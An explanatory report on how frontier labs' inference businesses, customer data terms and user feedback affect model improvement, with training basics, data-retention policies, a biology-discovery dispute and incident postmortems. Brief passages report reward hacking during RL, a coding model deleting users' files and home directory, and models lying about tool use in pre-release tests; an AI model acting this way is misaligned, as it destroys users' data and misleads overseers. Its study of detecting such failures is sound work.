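# Inference businesses, customer feedback and how fast frontier AI labs improve their models

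## How labs improve models, and where customers come in

A frontier AI lab builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable currently possible. Most frontier labs also sell the use of their models through chat apps, subscriptions and programming interfaces (APIs) that let other companies' software send requests. Running a trained model to produce answers is called *inference*, so a lab that sells access to its models has an *inference business*. Through this business, the lab earns money and learns what people want from a model and where it falls short. Both could plausibly help the lab build better models sooner, which would put a newer lab without customers at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends partly on how labs make models, because customer data is much easier to use in some steps than in others.

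### How a model comes about

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In *pretraining*, the lab runs through enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to better predict the next token (a chunk of text, often a few characters long). Anthropic's notice on model training compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, was trained on more than ten trillion tokens across all stages. The sources include web crawls, licensed collections, physical texts, the output of other models and user data, but the summary gives no figure for the share that came from users.

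Coding models now often also go through a middle stage, called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, an open recipe from October 2026, describes it as training on hundreds of billions of tokens of long texts and records of agents at work. An agent is a model that acts through tools instead of only answering.

*Post-training* turns the predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves tasks. In its simplest form, people write good answers and the lab trains the model to imitate them. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Labs can score code by running tests, but they can't test a letter of condolence that way, so they train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer.

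The arithmetic of a reward model is short. It gives each answer a number r, and the gap between two answers' numbers fixes the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training lowers −log P for the choices judges made, which adjusts the scores to fit their judgments. The reward model can then score millions of answers without anybody reading them. This is useful but risky, because the model in training may find answers that score well but that no person would like.

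### One request, from customer to training example

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a calendar app that shows meetings on the wrong day for users in Auckland. The service turns the request and the relevant files into tokens, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. Working as an agent, the model opens more files, runs the app's tests, reads an error and tries again. Inference uses the model's weights without changing them, so the model would be no better after answering a billion such requests.

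The developer keeps most of the fix, rewrites one function and types that daylight saving time is still broken. The session record now contains a task, a series of actions and two reactions, one explicit (the complaint) and one implicit (the rewritten function). The lab's terms and the customer's settings determine whether the lab may train on the record. If a user has given permission, Anthropic unlinks the session from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data before using it.

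Somebody still has to turn the remaining record into a training example. A contractor could write the correct fix for the model to imitate. The model could produce several fixes for a judge to rank, which gives comparisons for training a reward model. Or an engineer could rebuild the app's code as it stood that afternoon and add a test for daylight saving time, so that the model can practise the task many times and be scored by the test. This last option takes the most work, and it may be impossible if the lab never had all the code. The lab might also keep the task out of training and use it to evaluate the next checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

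### Where customers could help

The first way an inference business could speed improvement is by supplying **data to train on**, such as this session. RL needs a steady supply of tasks, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, points out that nobody has an equivalent of the internet for it. People must build most RL tasks from scratch, which takes a lot of labour. Carefully selected user data is the alternative, since customers bring fresh tasks every day and pay to do so, but selecting it is difficult. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a March 2026 paper, notes that effective methods for learning directly from conversations were still lacking, and proposes a way to learn from what users write after an answer.

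A second way is **quick discovery of failures**. The developer's complaint is useful even if the lab never trains on the session, because engineers who know that the model mishandles daylight saving time can write their own tasks about it. One clear report may be as useful as ten thousand, so a lab with a small service learns nearly as much about common failures as a lab with a big one. But a big service reveals rare failures much sooner. A failure that occurs in one session out of 100,000 turns up about ten times a day at a service with a million daily sessions, and about once in three months at a service with a thousand.

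Customers also bring in **revenue**, which pays for computing and staff even if no one at the lab reads their prompts. But serving customers also takes computing power, and outsiders can rarely see how a lab divides its chips between customers and model development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish this split as one of three measures of their pace.

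A customer may not provide all of these. A bank whose contract forbids training on its data pays the lab and may report a bug. A student on a free plan who has left the training setting on provides data, but the lab loses money serving them. Some of these contributions are also easier to replace than others. Investors can replace revenue and contractors can write tasks, but it is harder to hire people who will run into the failures that nobody thought to look for.

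### The precedent

Long before language models, people claimed that search engines improve with clicks. Each click is some evidence of which page answered the query, so the engine with the most users should improve fastest. Economists have since tested this claim. OpenAI's InstructGPT applied part of the idea to language models in 2022. It is several generations behind current practice but unusually well documented.

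Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a pretrained model with 175 billion weights, and took it through imitation, a reward model and RL. The prompts came partly from OpenAI's API customers and partly from paid workers, in proportions that shifted from step to step:

| Training step | Prompts from paid workers | Prompts from customers |
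|---|---|---|
| Imitation of written answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers supplied prompts here but did not judge the answers. About 40 contractors wrote the sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, guessing from the prompt alone what the customer had wanted. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first batch themselves, basing some on uses that people had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first model on that batch and released it in early 2021. The customer prompts that the researchers later used had been sent to this early version. A lab with no customers today faces much the same problem and can start in much the same way, by having contractors write the first prompts.

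The judges preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of academic language tasks, and the judges chose InstructGPT over that model 78% of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the mix of tasks. Academic collections lean towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

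That result suggests that customers' prompts are valuable, but other differences may have helped InstructGPT. It was trained with human rankings, which the FLAN model lacked, and its test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, although from different customers. The version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate written answers also did slightly better than the FLAN model, and paid workers had written almost nine in ten of its prompts. Prompts written by people imitating customers can apparently provide some of the same benefit.

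### Better liked, or more capable?

The training that pleased the judges also made the model worse at some other tasks. It fell behind GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, two public tests of reading comprehension, and on translation from French. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back in reduced these declines but didn't eliminate them. InstructGPT was plainly an improvement for OpenAI's customers, but it is less obvious whether it was a more capable model. "Faster improvement" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can refer to how well models serve customers or to what they can do.

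Faster improvement can mean quicker gains in what users value in a product, such as answers that follow the instruction, code that needs fewer corrections, shorter waits and lower prices. It can also mean quicker gains in general capability, the range and difficulty of problems a model can solve, including problems no customer has yet brought to it. A company can make good money from the first kind of gain alone. Anthropic sells Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. Anthropic (2026) scores Sonnet slightly lower on the company's index of combined test results, at 167.93 against 169.12 for Opus, but Sonnet will still be the better product for many customers.

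Product quality and general capability are measured differently. Measures of the product include judges' preferences on customers' own prompts, the share of suggested code that developers keep, the rate of complaints, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the outcomes. Measuring general capability requires tests that stay the same whoever the customers are, such as exams with fixed questions or indexes that combine many exams. METR, an independent evaluator, uses a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), warns that the capabilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure.

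Labs also watch pretraining loss, which measures how well the raw predictor compresses text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls it an excellent research tool, but it leaves out everything that RL adds. RL's contribution has grown a great deal since InstructGPT. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described post-training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the procedure used less than 2% of pretraining's compute and data and so could teach little that was new. In Kaplan's figures from December 2026, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 142.5.

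Large gains in general capability now come from the stage of training where customers' tasks and reactions are easiest to use. One can therefore no longer say, as one could with some confidence in 2022, that customer data improves the product and does little else. But the figures do not show that customers contributed to the gains. The RL behind them could have run entirely on problems that staff and contractors built, and one cannot tell from a jump in an index whether it did.

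The two senses have also moved closer together. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how labs released the flagship models of mid-2026 with results on long agentic tasks and economically weighted work, after older question-and-answer tests had stopped distinguishing the leading models. Realistic software tasks resemble customer requests, so training that helps with one probably helps with the other. Westover and Sheffield (2026) met the same difficulty when considering regulation in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They wanted to limit the computing that companies use for capabilities but not for "narrow product development", and they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a result about how much code users keep or how happy they are is not evidence of general capability until someone has tested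 for that too.

Customers could help a lab improve "faster" in two senses. They might give it a one-time gain, after which it improves at the same pace as everyone else, or they might raise its pace of improvement. A newcomer can eventually make up for a one-time gain, but it would fall further behind every year if the lab kept improving at a higher pace.

### Who is comparing with whom

Large services such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their own models from scratch and get data, failure reports and revenue from their customers all at once. They are the hardest cases to learn from because outsiders can't tell which of the three improved the models.

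A product company has customers and builds on somebody else's model. The usual examples are Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools. SemiAnalysis says selected user data let them post-train competitive models of their own without a lab's resources. Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained its SWE-2.1 model by applying RL to an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. These companies come closest to showing what customer data can do for a firm that hasn't paid for pretraining, but their success is limited evidence about the data because it also depends on the strength of the models they started with.

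A new lab with few or no customers lacks the usage data and income they provide, so it must find tasks, testers and money elsewhere. It can build on a published training process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six open models, comes with the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training. The lab's own staff can also provide usage data before it has sold anything. According to its summary for Opus 5, Anthropic may train on data from employees' use of internal models.

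## Which customer data a lab can collect and use

A lab faces more restrictions on using what customers type into a model than what its own staff type, and much of the customer text shows little about whether the model did well. A service that handles a billion messages therefore has far fewer than a billion useful training examples. The number depends on what the product records and what its customers have agreed to.

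### What a session leaves behind

Every service handles prompts and answers, but its operator learns whether the answers worked only if users can react to them or the model can check its work.

| Signal | How common | What the lab can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Every request | What people want, in their own words | Whether they got it |
| Answer | Every request | What the model did | Whether it was right |
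| Rating | Rare, often well under 1% of answers | That someone cared enough to judge | The reason, and what everyone else thought |
| Edit | Common in coding and writing tools, invisible in plain chat | Which parts the user changed | Whether the change fixed an error or suited a taste |
| Retry | Occasional | That the user wanted another answer | Whether the first was bad or the user was curious |
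| Follow-up message | Common in longer chats | Complaints, corrections and thanks | What silence means |
| Tool result | Nearly every step of an agent's work | Whether the code ran and the tests passed | Whether the tests covered what the user wanted |
| Final outcome | Rarely visible | Whether the work succeeded | Which of many steps deserves the credit |

Few users leave ratings, although ratings look like the simplest feedback to use. On one large service, users gave a "love" reaction to about 0.1% of answers. The people who do rate also aren't typical. Suppose 10% of 100,000 answers are bad, 2% of people who get a bad answer press thumbs-down, and 0.2% of people who get a good one press thumbs-up. The bad answers would get 200 thumbs-down and the good ones 180 thumbs-up, so more than half the ratings would be negative even though 90% of the answers were good. A lab can still use such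 ratings to compare two models if raters' habits stay the same, but it can't treat the share of negative ratings as the failure rate.

Users' follow-up messages are a more plentiful source of feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, annotated public chat records by hand and found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the chats. Some messages are easy to interpret, such as the complaint "Daylight saving time is still broken". Others are less clear. "Now do it in French" probably follows a good answer, but it might not. A user who leaves without replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

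A lab that uses edits to judge its model's code has to check them some time after the developer accepts a suggestion. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) reported that developers accepted nearly 30% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but a developer can accept a suggestion and delete it ten minutes later. With tool results, which agents produce constantly, a lab has to guess less about what people feel. But the calendar app's tests could all pass with the bug still there if nobody had written a test for daylight saving.

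The lab sees least when another company builds a product on its API. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the company's software normally resends the earlier conversation each time, including any tool results and follow-up messages. Ratings and edits stay in the company's own product. If a bank clerk throws away a letter the model drafted, the bank might know, but the lab won't unless the bank tells it.

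### What the terms allow

A lab needs separate permissions to store a conversation, read it and train on it. For example, it may keep a business customer's prompts for a month to catch fraud but have no right to train on them. Under *zero data retention*, the lab agrees not to store prompts or answers after serving the request, usually with exceptions to comply with the law or address abuse.

The following table gives the main rules as of early 2026 for OpenAI and Google, from 24 April 2026 for GitHub, and as of November 2026 for Anthropic.

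| Company | Consumers | Businesses and API customers | How long the company keeps data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains by default; users can opt out | No training unless the customer opts in | Consumer chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; API logs usually 30 days; zero retention for approved customers |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it | No training without explicit permission | Up to five years for consumer chats that users allow it to train on; at least 30 days for its strongest models, with some zero-retention exceptions |
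| Google (Gemini) | Trains by default for adults; users can turn activity storage off | No training on Workspace or paid API data without permission; may use free API traffic in most countries | 18 months by default for consumers, up to three years for chats that reviewers have read, 72 hours with storage off |
| GitHub Copilot | Trains by default on Free, Pro and Pro+ plans; users can opt out | No training on Business or Enterprise data | For businesses, no storage of prompts from the code editor; 28 days for most other prompts |

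All four companies either use individuals' data unless the person objects or ask for permission to use it, and they use businesses' data only if the business agrees. Some also offer free usage in exchange for permission. Google does this with its free API tier, and in 2025 OpenAI offered some API developers free daily tokens if they shared their traffic.

Anthropic adopted this arrangement only in 2025. Before then, it did not train its general models on consumer chats unless users sent feedback or otherwise opted in. In August 2025 it announced that Free, Pro and Max users would have to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and it gave existing users until 8 October to decide. The pop-up that asked them had the training switch on by default. For users who agreed, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years, saying that models take years to develop. The changes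 applied only to new and resumed chats.

In March 2026, GitHub also announced that it would train on individual users' prompts, suggestions and surrounding code from 24 April unless they opted out. It said it might share this data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. An outside lab whose model runs inside Copilot therefore earns money from the traffic without getting this data.

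Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a user's permission to train on their data covers whole conversations, including coding sessions on consumer accounts. It excludes incognito chats and the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, but it does cover text that the user copies from Drive into a chat. Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends Anthropic the entire related conversation, which it may train on and keep for up to five years. Anthropic may also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its safeguards team.

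A court can prevent a company from keeping its promises to delete data. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The order lapsed that September and never applied to customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like finding

Most customers can't check whether a lab trained on their text, and a dispute in autumn 2026 showed how quickly that can become a problem. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern's layout resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

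Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that draws on The New York Times's reporting. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team had shared.

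Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), citing CNN, reports that he kept dissertation drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot prove that it did. He finds it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

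Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records. A Turkish version in Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* has "users' input" instead of "user transcripts". Anthropic did not name a model, a type of account or a period in either version, and its statement about access covers only the molecular biology team.

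If the statement covers every Claude model, it seems to conflict with Anthropic's other documents. The consumer terms permit training on chats when the user agrees, and Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 lists user data among the model's training data sources. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search, or it may use "transcripts" for something narrower than "user data", such as raw conversations before filtering. Either reading would make the statement consistent with the terms. Anthropic could settle the matter by naming the model and the kinds of data it excluded.

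Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı in an October interview (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*) that extensions let Claude reach parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. If he was on a consumer plan with the training switch on, the terms would have let Anthropic train on drafts he pasted into a chat, but not on the raw files Claude reached through a connector. With the switch off, Anthropic could have used neither, unless he sent feedback or a safety system flagged the chat.

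The resemblance between the two findings is only weak evidence that anything leaked, because two groups that search similar DNA for similar enzymes may well find the same thing. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, Anthropic had told the agents to look for interesting enzymes of that family, and the repeats are right beside the gene. Bot Mutiny reports that Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems".

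Anthropic still lost some goodwill. Mestre said he would stop using Claude despite the company's denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. He told Anadolu Ajansı that researchers need explicit consent instead of unclear defaults, a firm separation between what a model sees while working and what it trains on, and auditable controls over connected services. He is one scientist, and his case doesn't show how many others feel the same. But experts with unpublished, difficult problems are among the users a lab would most like to learn from, and they have the most to lose if they misunderstand the terms.

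### Why the best-paying customers are often off limits

Large companies have lawyers to write such controls into contracts, and they objected in 2026 even when a lab asked only to store their data. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring storage for its strongest models, the widely available Fable line and the restricted Mythos line. The change affected only organisations that had zero retention, because Anthropic already kept consumers' chats. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise.

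Anthropic's reason was security. An attacker can spread a job over many sessions and stolen accounts so that each request looks harmless, and software that discards every conversation immediately can't connect the requests. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it was not after training data, and that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

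Even customers who believed that had trouble with the rule. A bank that lets a new company hold its data may have to notify its own clients, change contracts and arrange audits. Some firms work under rules about who may read legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so they couldn't let a lab's employees read flagged conversations. These objections would remain even if Anthropic published proof that it never trained on the data.

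In September Anthropic announced a different arrangement, developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account and can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read the text. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

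Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described this as a retreat after enterprises pushed back and noted that OpenAI had adopted zero retention first. "Drops" is too strong, because in November 30-day storage was still the default for every Fable and Mythos model, and Anthropic reserved the right to modify or withdraw the temporary exception. At least in June, some traffic to OpenAI's models could also be stored. A commenter in the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic* quoted Amazon documentation under which flagged traffic to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could be stored for up to 30 days, a much smaller demand than storing all traffic.

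Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to go public, discusses Fable's data retention issues on page 49, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz lists them among the reasons quarterly revenue growth slowed to 45%, along with dislike of several Opus models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can say how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule alone.

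The customers who pushed hardest for custody of their data were among the most valuable. Anthropic's discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Anthropic can charge them for Fable, but it can't train on their work without explicit permission, and under the new arrangement it may not store the work either. Product companies can hold the data instead. Cognition welcomed the arrangement because its customers' data and identities would stay with Cognition. With those customers' permission, Cognition could learn from their sessions, but the lab that supplied the model could not.

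Labs can still use some professional work. A programmer who runs Claude Code on a personal Max plan falls under the consumer terms, even when the project is a serious commercial one. Individual developers are unusually valuable to labs because they pay, bring hard tasks, and often leave a record of whether the code worked. Labs can expect to know much more about how independent programmers work than about how banks do.

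### Learning from use without training on the text

If a lab may store conversations but not train on them, it can still learn from them by counting how many cover each topic. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and uses them to group similar conversations. A model then names each group, leaving out private details, and the system discards groups with too few users. Human analysts see the remaining groups but not the conversations. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of a sample of one million chats with Claude.

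OpenAI does something similar. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had models classify messages so that no researcher read them. They also estimated from users' next messages whether each exchange had gone well. By July 2025, good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. They excluded deleted chats and users who had opted out of training, so these figures describe people who were willing to share.

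A lab can use such counts to guide training without training on customers' words. If users who ask for spreadsheet formulas in German complain twice as often as those who ask in English, the lab can add practice tasks with German requests for formulas. Anthropic's September 2025 *Economic Index* report also applied the method to a sample of API records from business use. It found that businesses handed whole tasks to the model in 77% of that use, compared with about half of use in the Claude app.

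The privacy protections limit what a lab can learn. A minimum group size hides very rare failures, which a large service is otherwise well placed to find, and zero retention leaves little to count. The line between counting and training is also debatable. If a model writes ten thousand practice tasks from a detailed description of what one industry's customers do, the lab has learned a good deal from those customers without using anyone's text. A careful business would want its contract to cover that as well.

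### From a billion messages to usable examples

The following example puts rough numbers on all this. **The shares are illustrative assumptions**, not any lab's figures.

| Step | Share kept | Messages left |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | – | 1,000,000,000 |
| Came from consumers, not businesses or the API | 50% | 500,000,000 |
| User allows training and did not use a private mode | 60% | 300,000,000 |
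| Passes filters for personal data and abuse | 80% | 240,000,000 |
| Has a hard enough task and some sign of whether the answer worked | 2% | 4,800,000 |
| Is not a near-copy of another task | 25% | 1,200,000 |

About one message in 830 remains after filtering. The permission steps remove 70% of the messages, and the search for informative ones removes 98% of the rest, because most people ask for things the model already does well and most leave no sign of how well it did.

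In the last step, the share of informative messages that add a new task probably falls as traffic grows, just as new words appear less often further into a long book. If the number of distinct tasks grows with the 0.8th power of the number of informative messages, twice the traffic brings only about 74% more distinct tasks (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). If the share of users who allow training fell from 60% to 30%, the lab would keep about 690,000 tasks rather than half as many (600,000), because some of the lost messages would have been duplicates. A coding service that could judge 10% of its sessions instead of 2% would have about 4.3 million tasks.

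On these assumptions, a small lab with a hundredth of the large service's traffic would have a fortieth as many distinct tasks. Its ten million messages would contain about 30,000 tasks, roughly the number of customer prompts that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in InstructGPT.

At the other extreme, a billion messages is not much for the largest services. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, or a billion roughly every nine hours. A service of that size can be extremely selective about the data it uses. If business contracts barred it from using half of its messages, it would still have plenty of examples overall, but too few of particular kinds of work. Collecting more consumer chats would add many essays and holiday plans, but very few attempts to reconcile a bank's accounts.

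## Finding failures and testing new versions on live traffic

A bank that forbids a lab to train on its letters can still tell the lab that Thai words have started appearing in them. The lab can act on that report without the right to train on the letters, but it needs enough detail to find the cause. Finding the cause has often taken weeks, even with millions of people using the model.

### From complaint to fix

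The calendar app that shows meetings on the wrong day in Auckland illustrates the steps. A developer complains, or a monitoring system shows that users in New Zealand are rewriting more of the model's date code than before. An engineer then tries to reproduce the failure. This can be the slowest step, because the failure may depend on the software version, the length of the session or the chip that served the request. Once the failure happens reliably, the engineer writes a test that the model fails now and should pass after the fix. The fix may be ordinary code, new training tasks for the next model, or a change to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a product sends to the model before the user's messages.

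The lab then releases the fix in stages, perhaps to staff, then to 1% of users (a *canary* group), then to everyone. Engineers watch for errors at each stage and restore the old version if something breaks. To find out whether the new version is better, the lab runs an A/B test, which usually takes far more traffic than checking for errors.

A canary release reveals only the failures its users run into. A lab needs about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. If its service handles a million sessions a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, collecting that many takes about a month.

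### Six faults at Anthropic

In August 2025 users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. At first Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the systems that serve the model. Users reported another decline in spring 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three changes to Claude Code and related products.

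| Fault or change | Began | Fixed | Delay | Why internal checks didn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | Only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected at first |
| Stray characters and syntax errors in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days | Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters only afterwards |
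| Software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 10 to 18 days | The bug came and went with unrelated settings |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted for the sake of speed |
| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | It happened only after a session had been idle for an hour |
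| A new instruction limited answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | The tests covered too few kinds of task |

The routing fault shows why a large number of reports can still be of little help. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two. Anthropic marked its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the fault began.

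Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Users who gave a thumbs-down therefore both reported a problem and let engineers examine the conversation.

The reasoning bug of March 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff. Customers could trigger it by stepping away from Claude Code for the length of a long lunch. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, helped to hide the bug. Staff were also using different builds of Claude Code from those the public used (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build, test every change to the system prompt more broadly,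 and roll out more gradually any change that might make the model less intelligent.

The lower reasoning setting was more a misjudgment than a fault. Anthropic had measured the trade-off in tests but overestimated how much customers valued speed. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so a lab that looked only at behaviour might have concluded that they were happy with it. Anthropic says it reversed the change on 7 April, but a week later Fortune (2026) still reported that the company was going to test high effort for Team and Enterprise customers.

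The six repairs returned a product to roughly its previous quality, but none made the underlying model more capable. Some of what customers contribute is help with problems caused by serving them. A lab with no customers would have avoided several of these faults, because it would not need to balance traffic from millions of people across three kinds of chip.

### When complaints lead back to training

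OpenAI also received a wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither staff use nor the main product statistics showed an obvious problem. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as customers and rebuilt the feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that served the session. They were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

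The engineers also looked for conditions under which users were more likely to stop using Codex. Users served by some older hardware were slightly more likely to stop, and direct tests also suggested that the hardware was a problem, so OpenAI removed it. After reports of answers that switched language in mid-sentence, the team found a bug that had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. But they found no single large cause. Customers were right about several faults, but the way they used Codex had also changed. More sessions relied on compaction, in which the model replaces a nearly full conversation with its own summary, and tests confirmed that the model did worse the more often this happened in a session.

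Other complaints do lead to changes in training. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed goblins in its responses asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the investigation of these complaints, which found that ChatGPT's use of it had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says the increase didn't look especially alarming at the time.

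ChatGPT mentioned goblins even more often with GPT-5.4. This time the engineers found that a personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That led them to the reward used to train the personality, which in 76.2% of the datasets they checked favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had then spread to answers without the setting. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was in training by then, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex.

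The quirk was mostly harmless, but it shows that customers can help a lab correct how it trains models without supplying the training text. This kind of correction can be slow. Engineers can withdraw a bad system prompt in four days, but by the time they understand a fault in a reward, it may already be in the next model.

Customers sometimes reveal when a known problem becomes serious. In July 2026 several people reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying this most commonly happened when users gave Codex full access without protective isolation. Sottiaux explained that the model tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI had documented related behaviour before the release. Users then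 found out what the problem did on real computers, in some cases by losing their data.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A lab with many stored conversations can search them for failures without waiting for complaints. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then judge whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the code deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and came back annoyed.

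Labs can also use past conversations to predict how a new model will behave before they release it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking a random sample of recent conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the lab repeats the count on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

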